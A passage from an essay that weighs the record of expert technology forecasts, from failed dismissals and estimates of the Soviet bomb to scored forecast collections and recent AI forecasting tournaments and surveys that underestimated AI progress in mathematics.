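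Their fullest list contains 31 forecasts, made between 1940 and 2023, of when cars would drive themselves. They grade 27 as too optimistic and the other four as undecided. Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) collects similar forecasts, including a 2016 prediction from *Business Insider* that ten million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020. Driverless taxis have since carried paying passengers in several American cities, so these forecasts were mostly wrong about when cars would drive themselves, not about whether they could.

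This list is also hand-picked, and eight of its 31 forecasts come from Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. Accounts of AI's early history have a similar problem. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, reviewed past AI forecasts and placed the peak of the excitement between 1956 and 1973, but found that people commonly exaggerate how extreme the best-known predictions were.

The same forecaster can appear on both lists. Stanford's AI100 project is on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list because in 2016 it expected self-driving cars by 2020. In a report that same year, the project also said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible, and Russell criticises the report for offering no argument. De Forest, who was right about radio, was wrong about the moon. People and institutions don't seem to err consistently in one direction, so it is hard to turn either list into a rule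 about whom to believe. Yet many people seem to reason from one list or the other. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes over AI's future rest largely on rival views of how technology has developed in the past.

### "Can" and "usually"

One well-attested failure is enough to refute the claim that a confident expert can't be wrong. If somebody says we don't need to prepare for a technology because a distinguished authority has ruled it out, Rutherford is a fair counterexample. So is Leahy, though there are doubts about his exact words and his field of expertise. Aird accepts this. He thinks the cases should change our views little unless we started out believing that experts are almost certainly right, but he adds that many people may start out believing that.

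No single case shows that experts who dismiss a technology are usually wrong, or that they are wrong more often than the experts who promise one. Ord needs neither claim, only a chance of error large enough to matter when the stakes are very high. Rabi had already made that argument in 1939 without supposing that Fermi was mistaken. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is equivalent, on average, to 80 million deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance is equivalent to 8,000. Governments would reasonably spend very different sums on the two risks, but Leahy's mistake is about equally good evidence for both.

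## What fuller records of expert forecasts show

A list of failed dismissals looks much the same whether experts are usually right or usually wrong. Better evidence comes from forecasts recorded in advance and later collected without regard to how they turned out. Few collections meet that standard, and most that do contain promises rather than dismissals.

### American estimates of the Soviet bomb

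After the United States used atomic bombs in August 1945, the new question in Washington was how soon the Soviet Union would have one. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. The historian Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects predictions by American officials, physicists and journalists, which ranged from two years to never. Gordin chose them to show the spread of opinion, so they aren't a complete record, but he included good guesses as well as bad ones.

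| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | six years | 2 years too late |
| General Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | perhaps two years | 20 months too early |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | five years | about 2 years too late |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | at least four years | at least 2¾ years too late |
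| CIA | September 1948 | probably mid-1953 | nearly 4 years too late |

Nearly everyone guessed a date that was too late. Vandenberg came nearest, and within six months he was saying, correctly, that the secret would last no more than five years. Bush had done better than any of them in 1944, when he predicted that the monopoly would last three or four years. The CIA had the least excuse, because it made its estimate only eleven months before the test, and even its earliest date, mid-1950, was too late.

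Groves knew more than anyone else in the table and made the worst forecast. He knew how hard it had been to build the factories, and he knew the closely guarded secret that a trust he ran had cornered 97% of the world's known uranium. The physicists had met many of their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them able to work out the science. But Gordin doubts that the physicists were right for the right reasons. The uranium shortage and ruined economy that Groves had in mind did slow the Soviet project more than anything else. Groves hadn't accounted for Stalin's ability to sacrifice the needs of civilians to get a bomb. He also seems to have ignored the Soviet spies inside his own project, although he knew more about them than the other forecasters did.

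Groves had been broadly right about his own bomb but was badly wrong about the Soviet one. He was an expert in construction, and his forecast about the Soviet bomb depended just as much on Soviet politics and on how much uranium was still in the ground.

The estimates also tended to cluster at five years, and people who gave that figure in 1945 gave it again in 1947 and 1949. They seldom specified whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile, and their reasons sometimes contradicted each other, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

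### Scored collections of technology forecasts

A handful of guesses about one event can't give a hit rate, so we need larger collections of forecasts. In one of the best known, from 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the year 2000. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to judge the list, and they rated about 45% of the forecasts as accurate. The experts gave their highest ratings to forecasts like cheap worldwide communication and the spread of computers in business, and some of their lowest to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

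The 45% success rate is well below what Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true, and he finds support in a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called those even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which allows probabilities up to 83%. They must have thought anything on the first list was likelier than that. On this reading they were wildly overconfident that new technologies would arrive, the opposite of Leahy's error.

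Military forecasts from the 1990s did better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examines 81 statements about 2020 from five sources, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), according to whether the technology existed anywhere in the world. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communications and computing averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright had found a similar split in the 1967 list, where about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, but fewer than half of the others were.

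Kott and Perconti also report a much lower figure from Fye and colleagues (2013), who found that only 14% of forecasts looking eleven or more years ahead succeeded. Different scoring rules probably explain much of the gap. Fye's team counted a forecast as a success only if the event came within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a 20-year forecast had to come true between year 14 and year 26. Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed by 2020, however early it had arrived. They also removed the forecasters' caveats and scored the forecasts two years before the deadline.

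None of these figures shows what share of dismissals prove wrong. A list of inventions expected to arrive can promise too much, but it leaves out dismissals like Leahy's. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they didn't count the technologies their forecasters missed, and they consider such misses just as serious as false promises. Their 81 statements include a couple of dismissals, such as one that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, but that is far too few to calculate a rate. Kahn and Wiener also listed ten "radical possibilities" that they did not believe would happen by 2000, if ever, but Albright's panel judged only the 100 innovations they had predicted.

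The closest thing to a fair sample is a small 1981 exercise on the future of mental health care, which is only loosely about technology. Forecasters considered 18 possible developments and expected nine to happen and nine not to. By 2011, they had been right about 13. Even if all five mistakes were among the nine developments they ruled out, they were right about the other four. That record doesn't fit Clarke's "very probably wrong", but nine cases are too few to settle much.

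Muehlhauser looked for better records for Open Philanthropy and was discouraged by what he found. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he observes that most arguments on both sides are anecdotal and explains why the systematic studies don't help much more. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. For example, a 1964 forecast that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000 could mean a single universal vaccine or several ordinary ones. Other forecasts are precise, but nobody kept the statistics needed to check them.

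Forecasters also rarely attached probabilities, so we can't tell whether being right half the time was good or bad. We also usually can't tell how hard the questions were, because nobody recorded what a simple method, like extending the existing trend, would have predicted at the time. The forecasters often had little reason to try hard, since no one planned to check their answers. Where one group beat another, the studies weren't designed to find out why, and it is unclear how far any of the results apply to new kinds of question. He found many of these faults in every study he identified, including Albright's and Kott and Perconti's, so 45% and 0.76 are rough figures at best.

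### Forecasts about AI that have come due

Recent forecasts about AI avoid some of these problems, because the organisers asked for probabilities and usually said in advance what would count as success. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects covered. Others were "superforecasters", generalists who had made very accurate predictions in earlier contests, mostly about world politics.

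The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the domain experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated how well AI systems would do on three standard tests, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

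Assigning a 2.3% probability to one outcome that then occurred could be bad luck. Across all four questions, the superforecasters assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the domain experts 24.6%. That looks more like bias, though the four questions aren't independent, since they all depended on how fast the same kind of AI system improved.

A larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), questioned 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, all of whom had recently published at one of six leading venues. For each of 39 tasks, about 250 of them estimated when AI would be able to do it. They expected AI to take longest to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. In the combined forecast, AI had an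 even chance of doing this by 2050.

In November 2026, mathematicians used AI to prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. The survey specified a solution "without more input from humans", so whether this proof counts depends on how much people contributed. If it does count, the researchers' date was 24 years too late. If it doesn't, AI still got most of the way in three years to a result they had expected to take a generation.

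The institute's newer panel used a looser wording that the proof clearly satisfies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists and staff of AI companies, how likely AI was to solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In June 2026, the median answer to a similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus (2024), about AI working independently, was still December 2035. Only 17 people had answered that question, and it also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

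These cases all point the same way, but an older set of forecasts does not. The 2016 round of the researchers' survey asked about 32 tasks, all of which the 2023 survey repeated with minor edits. The researchers' median answers in 2016 implied that AI would manage about nine of them by February 2023, and it had publicly managed about ten. These included four of the eight tasks that the researchers had thought at least as likely as not by then. The other four were beating the best players at StarCraft, beating people at Angry Birds, learning Atari games in twenty minutes of play, and folding laundry. AI managed six others before their median dates, including writing simple Python programs and giving good answers to open-ended questions. The count involves some judgement. For example, an AI had beaten 99.8% of StarCraft players but not the champions, and no laboratory seems to have tried very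 hard at Angry Birds.

The table puts these results together with two from the 2022 tournament on climate technology, where progress was much slower than forecast.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Progress compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (domain experts) | reached July 2025 | faster |
| Scores on three AI benchmarks | 7–20% and 21–44% for the scores reached | higher than expected | faster |
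| AI solves or helps solve a Millennium problem | 10% by 2027, 60% by 2040 | November 2026 | faster |
| AI solves a famous open problem unaided | even chance by 2050 | November 2026, if the Riemann proof counts | faster |
| 32 AI tasks, forecast in 2016 | about 9 by early 2023 | about 10 | about as expected |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $4.50 and $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg | slower |
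| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 320,000 and 600,000 tons | 10,000 tons | slower |

AI progress nearly overtook another forecast before the survey closed. The research group METR measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete, counted in the hours a human expert would need. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's median expert expected systems to handle tasks of 3.4 hours, with 80% success, by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, within about 10% of the forecast, with more than seven months of the year left.

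Recent expert forecasts about AI have mostly erred in the same direction as Leahy's, by underestimating the technology, and the largest errors have been in mathematics. The 2016 forecasts did not show this pattern, so it is recent and may not be a fixed habit of AI experts. The recent errors were also less extreme than Leahy's "never". The median expert who gave a Millennium problem a 10% chance of being solved by 2027 was allowing for what happened, much as Fermi did with the chain reaction.

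### Did the experts beat the generalists?

On the AI questions in the 2022 tournament, the domain experts clearly did better than the superforecasters. They did worse in the two climate cases, where technology moved slowly and they expected even cheaper hydrogen and even more carbon capture than the superforecasters did. The experts expected more progress in all six cases, which helped them only where a technology moved fast. Some of their success on AI may therefore come from a general optimism about their own subjects rather than knowledge of them.

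Over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Yet the typical individual forecaster was no more accurate than either of two simple rules, predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a good deal. These results suggest that someone in Truman's position would do better to ask many advisers and check the trend than to rely on the most senior adviser.

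The gap between the groups has since narrowed and, on some questions, reversed. Murphy and colleagues found that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed in 2025, with the experts expecting slightly more progress. By spring 2026, the superforecasters expected some advances sooner than the experts did. For example, they expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

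### From test results to effects on the world

A sceptic can accept all these surprises and still argue that being good at tests is different from changing the economy or endangering anyone. The best support for this comes from an earlier Metaculus tournament, whose questions Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of the 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts did not lean towards overestimates or underestimates. But forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies.

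Prieto notes that some of the measures had little to do with AI, including a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions also came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the pattern may no longer hold. Mathematicians had wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, which makes it a different kind of achievement from a test score. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because people or computers can check a proof line by line. Nobody can check a company's strategy or a new drug that way, so success in mathematics may come well before success elsewhere.

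In spring 2026, before the Riemann proof, the panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. It was defined as AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The experts' median date, if this happens, was 2050, while leaders of the top AI companies have given dates between 2026 and 2029. People who underestimated AI on mathematics may be underestimating it here too, but we can't tell from their past errors by how much, and the earliest of the company leaders' dates has nearly passed without such a system.

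Forecasts this far ahead also change by decades with the wording of the question, so they can't be very firm, whether they put an event early or late. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Asked instead when machines could do every occupation, they said 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues also found that people who named a year for a 50% chance of the first event put it 17 years away, while the answers of people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34.

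There is even less evidence about forecasts of danger, since the questions about catastrophe mostly run to 2030 or 2100. The 2022 tournament was meant partly to find out whether people who are good at short-range forecasts take a different view of the long-range risks. So far, the Forecasting Research Institute has found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 scored questions and estimates of the risks by 2100, so we can't use the surprise over the Olympiad medal to decide whose estimate of the danger to believe.
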